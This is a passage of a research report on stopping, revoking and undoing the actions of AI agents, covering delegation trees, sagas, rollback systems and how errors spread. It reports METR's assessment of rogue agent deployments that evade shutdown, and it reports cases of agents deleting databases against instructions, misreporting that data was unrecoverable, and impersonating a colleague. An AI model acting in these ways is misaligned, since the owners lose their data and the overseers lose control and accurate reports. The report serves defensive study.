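The position of a missed helper matters as much as the number missed. If the principal relies on each agent to pass the stop instruction down and one of the first five helpers does not respond, that helper and its 30 descendants keep running, whereas a failure at the lowest level leaves only one helper running. The principal also has to prevent agents from starting new helpers during the shutdown, so Zhu and Wang's procedure begins by blocking new grants under the old authority.

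*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the agent in charge pass any shutdown on to its sub-agents, much as one instruction reaches every machine in Yudkowsky's abortable plans. As a fallback, agents that lose their parent should shut down automatically after a set time. The platform should also cap how many sub-agents can run at once. With a cap of 20, at most 20 of the family of 155 could have been running when the principal tried to stop it.

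Stopping every descendant can be a mistake, however, because real delegation is not always a tree. Suppose that the invoice agent and a payroll agent both use the same translation helper. If the company withdraws the invoice agent's authority and stops everything below it, payroll loses its translator. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more exact rule, under which an agent loses its authority only if every chain of delegation that reaches it runs through the withdrawn grant. If *G* is the network of grants and *e* is the grant to withdraw, the agents to stop are

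reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

that is, those that had authority before the withdrawal and have none after it. The rule assumes that any one grant is enough. If the translator needed permission from both agents, withdrawing either grant should stop it.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had several parents, and 8 included sharing across organisational boundaries. Stopping the whole tree would have cut off agents with another valid grant in 320 cases, and the rule preserved all of them. A shutdown can also miss agents it should stop. If an agent's helper has started another agent on a partner's system, a shutdown confined to the company's own systems will not reach it. The workflows show that both problems can arise, but there are too few to show how common either is.

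Suppose the company withdraws the invoice agent's and the payroll agent's grants to the translator at the same time. If the software checks each withdrawal separately against the original network, each looks harmless because the other grant still appears valid. The translator would then keep running with no valid grant. Zhu and Wang add that when a shared helper does have another valid grant, the system should formally move its remaining work to that grant. Otherwise the helper could finish the withdrawn agent's work under cover of its other job.

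Labels can make it easier to stop a chain of delegated access. On AWS, a program can use one role to assume another, which makes it hard to see who started the chain. An administrator can require a "source identity", which nobody can change once it is set and which carries over from role to role. A single rule denying that identity then blocks requests from the whole chain without affecting other users of the same roles.

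### Confirming that use has stopped

A lack of activity is weak evidence that a revocation has worked. A nightly job, for example, makes no requests during the day whether or not somebody has disabled it. A failed attempt, such as a rejected test request with the old key, is better evidence.

Logs can help, but they may not separate one key from another. Leon found that Google's console groups requests made with any deleted key under the label "apikey:UNKNOWN", so a reader cannot tell whether they come from the leaked key or from an old program that still carries a different deleted key. Leon advises treating deletion as taking 30 minutes and watching for successful requests during that time.

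A principal can also undo its own revocation by removing a block too early. When an administrator blocks a user who has an active session, AWS's *Revoke user access* advises leaving the block in place for at least 12 hours, because the session would regain its access if the block were removed before the session expired. Microsoft notes that Entra cannot directly revoke a session issued by another application, so that application has to end it.

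Zhu and Wang's procedure has three possible results: the authority has no remaining way to act, something is still live, or the evidence is missing and the answer is unknown. Waiting does not turn an unknown result into a success, and the result stays unknown if an outside service has no way to check, block, expire or confirm an operation. In their tests, which used no real providers, a previously scheduled action still went through in three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew the authority at its source. It failed in the two runs that also installed a block at the receiving service. An inventory therefore needs an entry for artifacts that the principal has tried to revoke but cannot confirm are revoked.

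### The invoice company's job and key

Suppose the scheduled job in the invoice case runs at 2 a.m. every night and uses the access key to read the customer database. The company needs to revoke both the job and the key, because anyone with a copy of the key can still open the database after the job is deleted. If the company deletes only the key, the job will still start and fail every night, and it will work again if someone supplies a new key.

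At 9:00 the company removes the job from the scheduler and checks that no run is still in progress. It searches its logs for anything the agent did with the key, including creating other credentials, and then deletes the key. At 9:30 it tries the old key and confirms that it is rejected. The next morning it checks that nothing ran at 2 a.m.

Neither artifact can act any longer, but the 200 customer records still contain the agent's changes and the 30 emails are still in customers' inboxes. Revocation has dealt with 2 of the 233 artifacts.

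### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

The invoice company's agent does not resist being stopped. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the most capable agents could start and maintain a rogue deployment, meaning one that runs without human knowledge or permission. It covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

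Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored them. METR used this, along with its own evaluations and public documents, to assess whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a rogue deployment. The companies could approve or withhold their own non-public information, but had no right to approve the public report.

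METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment. According to its summary of the findings, they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or made one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. Agents did much worse on tasks that needed stealth, strategic judgment or an understanding of an adversary. The incidents METR listed included deception and overreach, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

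The findings on hiding and surviving both depend on the company already trying to shut the deployment down. In the message-board case, about three weeks passed between OpenAI's network-scanning alert and its full investigation. A small deployment that nobody is looking for could last much longer than METR's conclusion about determined shutdowns might suggest.

The assessment also depended on the companies' cooperation. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR says that wanting to maintain good relations influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. It expected plausible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

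## Reversing changes already made

The invoice company has to reverse or compensate for each of the 200 customer record changes and the 30 emails. How much it can correct depends on the kind of action the agent took and on what has happened since.

### What an undo can achieve

Actions fall into four classes according to what an undo can achieve.

| Class | Result of an undo | Example from the invoice case |
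|---|---|---|
| Nothing to undo | The action changed nothing | The agent reads an invoice |
| Exact inverse | A second action restores the earlier state | The agent changes a record, and the company has the old value |
| Compensation only | A further action makes up for the first, at some cost | The agent emails a customer the wrong amount |
| No remedy | Nothing restores the earlier state or makes up for the loss | The agent emails one customer's debts to another |

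Database researchers made similar distinctions decades ago. A database groups operations into transactions, and when a transaction fails partway through, the database undoes any changes it has already made. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Jim Gray set apart "real actions", which nobody can undo once they have happened, such as a cash machine paying out money. If a withdrawal fails after the machine has paid out, the bank can restore the customer's balance, but the customer still has the cash.

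Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, define the four classes formally for AI agents. They split an agent's state into its context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, and the state of the world, which software can restore only in part. An action *a* has an exact inverse if there is another action *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) = identity,

meaning that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Creating a file and then deleting it is one of their examples. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some other action leaves the world in a state that is acceptable under the user's current instructions. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or if the cost would be prohibitive.

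Acceptability here depends on the user's instructions, so a correction sent to an angry customer counts as full compensation if the user is content with it, whatever the customer thinks. The term "idempotent", used here for actions that change nothing, can mislead. Programmers normally use it for actions that have the same effect whether done once or many times, including some that do change the record, such as marking an invoice as overdue.

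*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a more detailed scheme, with a fifth class for actions that are hard to recover from. Recovery from these takes a person, an outside process or an open-ended amount of effort, as when somebody has lost access to an account. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change something, they labeled 115 as irreversible and only 31 as having an exact inverse.

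Sufi then reviewed a sample of the labels with AI assistance, and the results show that such labels are unsettled. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 put the tool in a class harder to undo, and 6 put it in an easier one. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had rated as having an exact inverse, but only 2 tools had that rating after the review. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could carry out the recovery, neither of which can be determined from a tool's name.

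### What moves an action between classes

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact inverse: a complete record of the earlier state, a principal who can restore it without help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can satisfy only the first. Whether an action meets these conditions, or how far short it falls, depends on how much time has passed, who has seen the result, what it triggered, and what the undo costs.

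Many inverses expire. A hotel may allow free cancellation until a certain date and then charge for a night's stay. Deleting a file has an exact inverse for as long as the backup exists. If the invoice company's mail system held every outgoing message for ten minutes, the company could stop an email during that time, but afterwards it could only send a correction.

A change to a customer's balance is easy to reverse before anyone outside the company sees it. Once the customer has read the wrong figure, the company can restore the record, but the customer will still have seen the error. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. When a notification is only incidental to an action, they class the action by whether its main change is recoverable. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every notification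 would often choose a higher class.

An action can also trigger others. Shi and DiFranzo point out that reverting a local file does not retract a software release already built from it. If the new balance in a customer's record caused the ordering system to block the customer's next delivery, restoring the old balance might not lift the block. Each triggered effect has to be undone separately, and copies that have reached other organisations are even harder to retract.

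Compensation that works for four customers may cost too much for 4,000. Whether a change can be reversed also depends on who has to act. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) uses only two classes, and calls an effect reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot. It therefore counts a deletion from somebody else's remote store as irreversible, even though the store's owner might restore the file after a phone call. Under the revocability test, the file is recoverable because the principal can make that call, although recovery involves some delay and depends on the owner's goodwill.

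Waghmare and Sufi show that small details can affect whether closing a browser tab is reversible. They typed a draft into a web form, closed the tab and reopened it. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored a draft in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost a draft in a richer text editor. The test setups differed, so the browsers may not explain the whole difference, but the agent's action, closing a tab, was the same every time.

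### A score for a whole task

Zhai and colleagues also propose a *reversibility ratio* for a whole task *T*:

ρ(*T*) = (tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse) / (all tools available for *T*).

Suppose the invoice agent has six tools, for reading invoices, editing records, scheduling jobs, creating keys, sending emails and publishing a data feed. Reading changes nothing and the next three actions have exact inverses, so the ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67. The company can calculate this before the agent starts, and can raise it by removing the email or data feed tool.

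The ratio ρ doesn't account for how often an agent uses each tool. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a run of *n* actions should contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* whose undo has an unavoidable cost. For the invoice agent's 233 changes, this predicts at least 78, but the agent made only 31, by sending 30 emails and publishing one feed. The prediction holds only if an agent uses its tools about equally often, and it can also be too low. An agent with ten tools, only one of which sends email, has a ratio of 0.9 even if it sends 3,000 messages.

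The experiment used three simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging a trip, and writing and publishing a report. The user changed the instructions just after the agent took its first step that could not be exactly undone. For example, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had emailed a proposal for an indoor dinner. One method undid the work back to the earliest step that conflicted with the new instructions and continued from there. Another undid everything and started again. Over 144 runs of each method, an AI judge gave them similar average scores, 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. The first method discarded an average of 0.78 finished steps per run, and the second discarded 11.41.

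An agent that knew the final instructions from the beginning scored 3.79. The gap between this agent and the one that undid only the conflicting work was 0.19 points when every tool was reversible, 0.77 when 75% of tools were, 0.68 at 50% and 0.44 at 25%. Changing the instructions late therefore had a larger effect on the score when some tools had no exact inverse, but the effect shrank as the share of reversible tools fell from 75% to 25%.

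*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) scores a sequence of actions by its least reversible step rather than by the share of actions that are reversible. A step with an exact inverse scores up to 1, a compensable step loses points according to the loss it leaves behind, and an irreversible step scores 0. A run of 232 reversible changes and one irreversible bank transfer would score 0, even though more than 99% of its actions are reversible. The share is more useful for estimating how much cleanup a task may need, and the lowest step score is more useful for deciding whether to let an agent act without asking.

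Kang and colleagues used their score to block any change that fell below 0.80. They tested the block on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with six models and three kinds of business. The average task-completion score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, where a mistaken booking is hard to reverse, but the two strongest models did worse there. The benchmark rewards finishing the task, so it does not measure how much harm the blocking prevented.

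### How a saga works

For actions that are already complete, the standard recipe comes from *Sagas* (1987) by the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. A database normally locks the records that a transaction is using until the transaction ends, so one that runs for hours keeps everybody else waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem split a long transaction into short ones, *T₁* to *Tₙ*, each of which takes effect at once and has a compensating transaction, *C₁* to *Cₙ*. Either all of the steps run, or, if the step after *Tⱼ* fails, the system runs

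*T₁*, *T₂*, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C₂*, *C₁*.

Suppose the invoice agent has three steps to complete for each customer, which are to change the amount owed, email the customer, and post the new amount to the partner's feed. For one customer the saga might run as follows:

1. The software logs the customer's number, the old amount of $400, the new amount of $420, and the compensating step, which is to write $400 back. It then changes the record and marks the log entry as complete.
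2. It logs the email along with its compensating step, a correction, and sends the email.
3. It logs the feed entry and tries to post it, but the partner's system rejects the entry.
4. It reads the log backwards. The rejected entry left nothing to compensate, so it sends the correction and then writes $400 back into the record.

The software logs each step before taking it. If it acted first and crashed before writing the entry, nobody would know that the step needed compensating. But if it crashes after logging a step and before marking it complete, the step may or may not have happened, so the software has to check before it undoes anything.

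Running the compensating steps in reverse order protects later steps that depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a customer account and then adds an invoice to it, deleting the account first would leave an invoice with no account. Reverse order works less well for the email, because a customer who reads the correction immediately and logs in may still see $420. The company would do better to restore the record before writing to the customer. To choose the right order, it needs to know which steps depend on each other.

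A saga also lacks some of the protection of an ordinary transaction. Other people can see the $420 between the first step and the last, and a clerk might quote it over the phone. Undoing every step can be excessive. If $420 was the right amount, a fault in the partner's feed makes the company withdraw a correct bill and apologise for it.

### The 200 records and the 30 emails

Suppose the invoice agent finished without technical failure, but added a late fee that the company had abolished. All 200 amounts are wrong, and 30 customers have received an email with the wrong amount. The company notices at 9:00 the next morning. Its log holds the old and new amounts for every record.

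By then, 183 of the records are exactly as the agent left them. In 12 others, a clerk has updated a phone number. In the last 5, the amount has changed again, because four customers have paid and the clerk has corrected one balance by hand. The company can write a rule that restores a record's old amount only if the record still shows the amount the agent wrote. The rule repairs 195 records, keeps the 12 new phone numbers, and leaves 5 records for a person to settle.

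Restoring last night's copy of the whole table would be quicker, but it would also erase the 12 phone numbers, the four payments, the clerk's correction and any customer who signed up that morning.

Without a record of the old amounts, the company would have to work them out. This might be possible if the agent added 5% to every amount, but it would be much harder if the agent had replaced each amount with a figure it calculated itself. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) found a similar contrast in reversing a change to an agent's instructions. Restoring a saved copy of the old instructions brought back the agent's earlier behaviour. An undo written by a model that could not see the old instructions did not, though the researchers tried only three closely related versions.

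The emails are harder to reverse, and they differ in what can be undone even though the agent sent all 30 with the same tool. Suppose 25 of the customers have not paid, so a correction is enough. Four have paid and need a $20 refund each, a total of $80 plus some staff time. The last email went to the wrong address and revealed another customer's debts. The company can tell that customer and apologise, but it has no remedy for the disclosure, so this email fails the revocability test. Even after the corrections and refunds, all 30 recipients will still have received a wrong or misdirected bill.

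### Undo systems for agents

Developers began building undo into agent software soon after agents could act on outside systems. Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley proposed GoEX in 2024. It let people check an action after it had happened, and depended on either undoing the action or limiting in advance the damage it could do.

SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng published in 2025, applies sagas to groups of agents. A language model writes a plan, a person approves it, and the model turns it into code that pairs each operation with a compensating one. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating operations in reverse order. A separate agent checks the results for both errors of meaning and technical faults.

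STRATUS, another 2025 system, repairs failures in cloud services. According to Kang and colleagues, it breaks a repair into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each one. An undo agent keeps a stack of every action taken. The system measures the failure's severity before and after each transaction and reverts the transaction if severity has increased. This catches a repair that runs without error but still does harm, provided that the measure reflects the harm.

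Both systems give a language model some of the work of recovery. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software for most of it. RAC records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, it retries if the fault looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool, and then compensates for every completed call, beginning with the latest. The agent receives a summary of what happened and decides what to do next. Developers can list the compensating tool for each tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", or let a model work it out.

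Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent, with an agent whose instructions included examples of recovery, and with SagaLLM. They ran each task three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a light model from 2025. The hardest tasks involved failures that the instructions did not mention.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
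| A machine breaks down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the first two need cancelling | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

A stronger model did not help with the flight task, the purest test of undo. When Perera and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-5.4, every system failed all three times. Compensation can also run out of control. In one extra test without limits on tokens or planning rounds, SagaLLM replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it aborted.

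RAC's lead over SagaLLM calls for some caution because Perera and colleagues had to repair the published SagaLLM code, which failed to run, and three runs per task are too few to separate 1 success from 2. The results on easier tasks also depend on what counts as success. On telecom problems in τ²-bench, SagaLLM succeeded 100% of the time and RAC 99%, but an agent could succeed there by handing the customer to a person and leaving nothing behind. Counting only completed tasks, RAC's rate was 99% and SagaLLM's was 2%.

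If RAC cannot find a compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having had no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because otherwise RAC would raise an error every time an agent printed a line of text. But RAC then can't distinguish an action with no remedy from one with nothing to undo. For the misdirected email, it would find "send correction" or nothing, and in both cases it could report a completed rollback. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a safer design in which, before a rollback, a dialog shows which steps the software can restore and which it can't.

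Few studies of agents that keep state between sessions address undo. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that 27, about 6%, offered any mechanism for rolling back decisions that stored state had affected. Those 27 cover three different kinds of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after the state became corrupted or what resources it required. The survey's searches deliberately favoured topics such as rollback and deletion, so the low count is unlikely to result from overlooking less popular parts of the field.

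### How an undo can do harm

Undoing an action can have side effects of its own. Waghmare and Sufi ran six common tools and then tried to undo their effects. Deleting a new database table with automatic row numbers left behind an empty internal table that the database had created for the numbering. When an agent committed changes during a merge in Git, a version-control system, the documented undo restored the files but lost the markers recording that a merge was in progress. The leftover table is probably harmless, but the missing markers could confuse the next person to work on the merge.

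A more serious problem is that undoing an agent's change can erase somebody else's later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, made a second edit on behalf of a colleague, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. The second method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since, so it kept the colleague's work but also left the agent's edit in place. The third method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. If the colleague had changed a different paragraph, it removed only the agent's edit, and if both had changed the same line, it left the decision to a person.

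With Git, the undo command removed a colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, because the command steps back by one commit and the colleague's was the latest. The colleague's file stayed on disk. In a database test, deleting the agent's table also erased a row that somebody had added to it later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the original state would have passed.

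Retrying after a fault can repeat an action that has already succeeded. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on lost acknowledgements, where a server carries out a request but the connection drops before the agent receives confirmation. An agent renewing a subscription may then see an error, try again and charge the customer twice. Two small open-weight models attempted 12 office tasks with and without this fault. They completed 83.54% of the tasks without it, and recovered from it 46.72% of the time on tasks they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying produced duplicates in 53.33% of trials.

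One protection against duplicate requests is an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Attaching keys to every request reduced duplicates only to 45.42%, because only three of the 12 services checked the keys. Those three had no duplicates. Another three avoided duplicates for other reasons, such as a database rule that rejected a second copy. An agent's developer therefore can't provide this protection alone, because the outside service must also check the keys.

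Restoring an agent from a checkpoint raises the same problem on a larger scale, because the agent returns to a point before it made the payment, but the payment remains. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks that save an agent's progress so that it can continue after an interruption. According to the documentation for one of them, CrewAI, a restored run will not repeat completed work, but in Khan's tests it did. LangGraph did not repeat work after a pause for human input, but repeated some after a crash. Khan also had several processes answer the same request for human approval at once. In 36 of 40 test conditions, the approved action happened as many times as there were processes, so a single approval could result in one invoice being paid five times.

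Restoring a checkpoint can also revive authority that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager gives an agent a token that approves one deletion. The agent uses it, and somebody then restores an earlier checkpoint in which the token is still unused. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how a malicious employee could do this to redirect the agent to a different deletion. In another attack, a supplier that runs one of the agent's tools causes a crash just after the agent pays it. The restored agent pays again with a new reference number, and the supplier can repeat the attack. To prevent both attacks, the record of payments made and approvals used has to be kept outside the state that the checkpoint restores.

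Finally, restoring the agent may not fix the original mistake or undo its effects. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had a model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agents' state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or rule that the restored agents would have followed again. In one run, an agent that could not find a colleague called Alex Turner in the company chat renamed its own account "Alex Turner", and restoring the agent from a checkpoint would not have changed the name back. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses both problems by restoring the agent's context together with its surroundings and letting it keep a memory of the failed attempt. It can restore only the surroundings that the software controls.

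### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database without permission from its owner, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, this was wrong. A Replit spokesperson said that the company's checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had hallucinated its answer. Replit later changed the agent to search the company's documentation before answering.

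The deletion of Lemkin's database was therefore exactly reversible all along, but he could have lost the chance to reverse it by believing the agent. A principal who thinks recovery is impossible may rebuild the database by hand or let the backup expire. The revocability test depends on what the principal can do, and in practice that includes knowing the option exists. The agent that caused the damage was a poor source on whether it could be undone, just as agents can be poor sources on what they have left behind.

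The second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting the company's database. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. The agent had instructions not to take destructive or irreversible actions without permission. When Jer Crane, the founder, asked for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken and called the deletion of a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible".

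Crane said during the incident that three months of reservations and new customer sign-ups were gone. PocketOS recovered its data two days later. Mallett does not name the source of the recovered copy, so it is unclear from this case which kind of backup made the recovery possible. Until the data was restored, the rental businesses that used PocketOS's software had no access to their bookings or customer records. The outage lasted 12,000 times as long as the deletion, and recovering the data did not undo the disruption to those businesses over the weekend.

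## Effects that spread through data, email and other systems

Restoring the invoice company's 200 records does not undo what other programs and people did with the wrong amounts in the meantime. A report may have included them in its totals, a partner may have copied them, and a customer may have paid one.

### The spread of an effect

One way to keep track is to draw a graph in which every record, file, program run and message is a node. An arrow runs from A to B if B read A, or if some program or person computed B from A. The spread of an artifact *a* is then everything the arrows lead to, directly or through other nodes:

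spread(*a*, *t*) = all nodes at the end of some path of arrows that starts at *a*, as of time *t*.

Suppose the agent wrongly records a customer's balance as $420, a nightly report adds up all the balances, and a finance manager copies the total into a slide. Correcting the record afterward leaves the existing report and slide wrong.

A full undo has to check everything the error could have reached, because anything it skips may still contain the error and pass it on, even back to where it started. If the ordering system keeps its own copy of each balance and writes it back to the customer table every night, the $420 that the company removed in the afternoon will be there again the next morning. Some of what the undo checks will still be correct, such as a report that read the record only to count customers.

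The spread also grows with time, because a later correction does not undo a program's earlier reading of the old value. If each affected item led to one new affected item every hour, a single wrong balance at 23:00 would become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 affected items by 09:00. Real growth is less regular and depends on which people and programs read the data.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers used PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to publish versions of LiteLLM, a popular package, that stole credentials from any machine that installed them. The first report reached PyPI after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the versions 1 hour 12 minutes later. By then they had been downloaded over 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. If the rate was steady, about 56,000 of those downloads came after the first report.

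### Following the arrows

Given a record of the arrows, the principal can repair the spread step by step:

1. Mark the bad item, such as the agent's change to a balance, and restore the earlier value.
2. Find everything that has read the item since, and take the earliest reader first.
3. Compare what that reader saw then with what it would see now. If the two are the same, leave it alone.
4. If they differ, restore whatever the reader produced to its earlier state and run it again on the corrected input. Treat any result that changes as a new bad item and go back to step 2. If the reader should never have run at all, skip it instead of running it again.
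5. Where an arrow leads to a system the principal cannot change, stop and list the item for whoever can.

This procedure runs forward in time and also repairs work by people and programs that had nothing to do with the agent, whereas a saga compensates for its own steps in reverse order.

Security researchers developed the method to undo an intruder's actions after a break-in. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, a system that records how actions and data depend on one another on a single Linux computer. In the paper's main example, an attacker, Eve, adds an account for herself to the computer's password file. An administrator then adds an account for Alice, and Alice logs in. Restoring the old password file would delete Alice's account along with Eve's. Retro restores the file, reruns the command that added Alice, and checks whether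 her login would have read a different entry. It would not, so Retro leaves everything Alice did untouched.

The comparison in step 3 saves a lot of work. In a test based on a real attack, in which the intruder changed the administrator's password, Retro had to repair 1 process and 4 files with the comparison, and 430 processes and 274 files without it. The difference was this large because nearly everything on a computer is connected to the password file.

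Rerunning actions during a repair can cause new problems. Linux gives each new account a number, and Alice's number depended on Eve's account already existing. Without Eve's account, Alice would have received a different number, and Retro would have had to redo her entire session. Kim and colleagues changed the command that creates accounts so that a repair tries the original number first. An agent's leftovers could cause the same trouble. If the invoice agent had created one extra invoice, removing it and rerunning the night's work might renumber every later invoice, including some that customers had already received.

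Retro repaired all ten attacks in the tests. Six needed no human input, and two needed somebody to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker. In the other two, a person had to redo some of the affected work. The hardest attack to repair replaced the computer's login program, so every later login depended on the attacker's version. Retro had to repair 530 processes and 303 files, and the comparison did not reduce that work. The administrator would also have had to repeat each login session by hand, which Kim and colleagues concede would not be practical on a real system. Retro was still useful there for listing the sessions to check.

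Recording the arrows slows a computer and fills its disk even when nothing goes wrong. A website for submitting conference papers ran 35% slower with Retro and produced 4 GB of logs a day, so a 2 TB disk could hold more than a year's worth. A computer that constantly rebuilt the Linux kernel ran 89% slower and filled the same disk in about two weeks. Adding a second processor core removed most of the slowdown. Once Retro deletes old logs to make room, it can no longer repair an intrusion that began during the period they covered, and a patient attacker could stay hidden until then. An ordinary mistake can also go unnoticed that long if nobody checks the customer balances until the annual audit.

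### Repair across organisations

Without a record of how effects spread, people have to trace them by hand. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich cite a break-in at SourceForge, a software hosting site, in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*. Recovery took SourceForge's whole team five days, with no guarantee that they had found every effect.

*Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) extended the method to services run by different organisations. In its system, Aire, each service keeps its own log and attaches an identifier to every request and reply it exchanges with other services. When a service discovers an error, it first repairs its own data. It then contacts each service directly affected, gives the identifier of the old message, and requests that the service replace or cancel that request, add a request that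 should have been made, or replace a reply. The other service then repairs its own data and contacts others in turn.

Aire has no central coordinator, since no single organisation has everybody's trust. If a service is offline, Aire queues the repair messages for it until it returns and continues the repair elsewhere. If Aire waited for every service, an attacker could block the whole repair by involving a server that never answers.

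To test Aire, Chandra and colleagues linked a question-and-answer site, a login service and a site for sharing code. An attacker exploited a mistaken setting in the login service to post a question under someone else's name, and 100 legitimate users then used the services as normal. Aire started the repair from the mistaken setting and re-ran 2 of the login service's 9 requests, 105 of the question site's 2,196 and 1 of the code site's 496. The question site needed the most re-runs because the attacker had posted early, and every later visit to the list of questions depended on that post.

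Repairing the question site took 84 seconds, compared with 178 seconds for the original activity. Each request took about ten times as long to repair as it had taken to run, so if the attack had touched more than about a tenth of the requests, the repair would have taken longer than the original activity. A service also had to stop its normal work during repair. In everyday use, Aire added 19% to 30% processing overhead to the question site and stored 6 to 9 KB per request. A year of logs would fit on a 3 TB disk.

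These tests used attacks that the researchers had built, because in 2013 they knew of no real one that had spread between web services in this way. Aire also stopped at several boundaries:

- Every affected service has to run Aire. If one does not, Aire can only notify an administrator, and anything downstream of that service remains unrepaired.
- Each service decides which repairs to accept, because anyone who could order a repair could rewrite the past. In the tests, a repair had to come from the user who had made the original request. If that user's login had expired, the repair waited until they logged in again.
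- Aire could reverse unauthorised changes but not unauthorised reading. Chandra and colleagues suggested that it could at least list the confidential data that somebody saw only because of the attack.

Chan and colleagues argue that rollbacks are immediately useful against a malfunctioning agent even if few others adopt them, whereas a protocol for communication between agents needs both parties to adopt it. Their claim about rollbacks is true of effects inside one organisation. Aire suggests it is much less true once effects have spread to others, because repair stops at the first service that does not take part.

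### The partner's feed, before and after the export

Suppose the invoice company's partner is a lender that uses the feed to set credit limits for the same customers. The agent finishes changing the records at 22:30, and the scheduled job exports the balances to the feed at 02:00.

| Time | Event | Items added to the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 22:30 | The agent finishes changing the balances | 200 records |
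| 02:00 | The job exports the balances | 200 feed entries |
| 03:00 | The lender copies the feed | 200 copied balances |
| 04:00 | The lender recalculates credit limits | 200 limits |
| 07:00 | The lender emails customers whose limits have fallen | 12 emails |

If the company notices the mistake at 23:00, it restores 200 records. Nobody has worked on them since 22:30, so there are no conflicts, and at 02:00 the job exports the correct balances. The lender never receives a wrong figure. (The agent's own 30 emails to customers are a separate matter.)

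At 09:00 the spread contains 812 items. The company can repair 400 of them itself by restoring the records and running the export again. The other 412 are in the lender's systems or its customers' inboxes, and the company may not know that they exist because its log ends with the lender's download at 03:00.

Once the company tells the lender, most of the repair is quick. The lender copies the corrected feed and recalculates the limits. Because it sets limits in steps of $500, a $20 late fee changed only 12 of them, and the other 188 customers need no further repair. The 12 emails about changed limits need corrections. One of those customers may have cancelled an order at 08:00 after reading that their credit had been cut, and neither company has a record connecting the cancellation to the late fee.

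Correcting the next feed may not repair everything. If the company publishes corrected balances the following night without telling the lender, the lender's software will overwrite the old ones and probably raise the 12 limits again, but nobody will have a reason to write to the 12 customers. The company needs to tell the lender which entries were wrong and during what period.

Delay can limit the spread. PyPI recommends "dependency cooldowns", settings that make a computer ignore any package version published in the last few days, so that researchers have time to find and remove malicious ones. The company could similarly export only balances that have been unchanged for at least 12 hours. The agent's changes would then have missed the 02:00 export, and undoing them at 09:00 would have been soon enough. The drawback is that the lender works from older figures. PyPI notes the same drawback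 for cooldowns, which can also delay urgent security fixes.

### Messages that somebody has read

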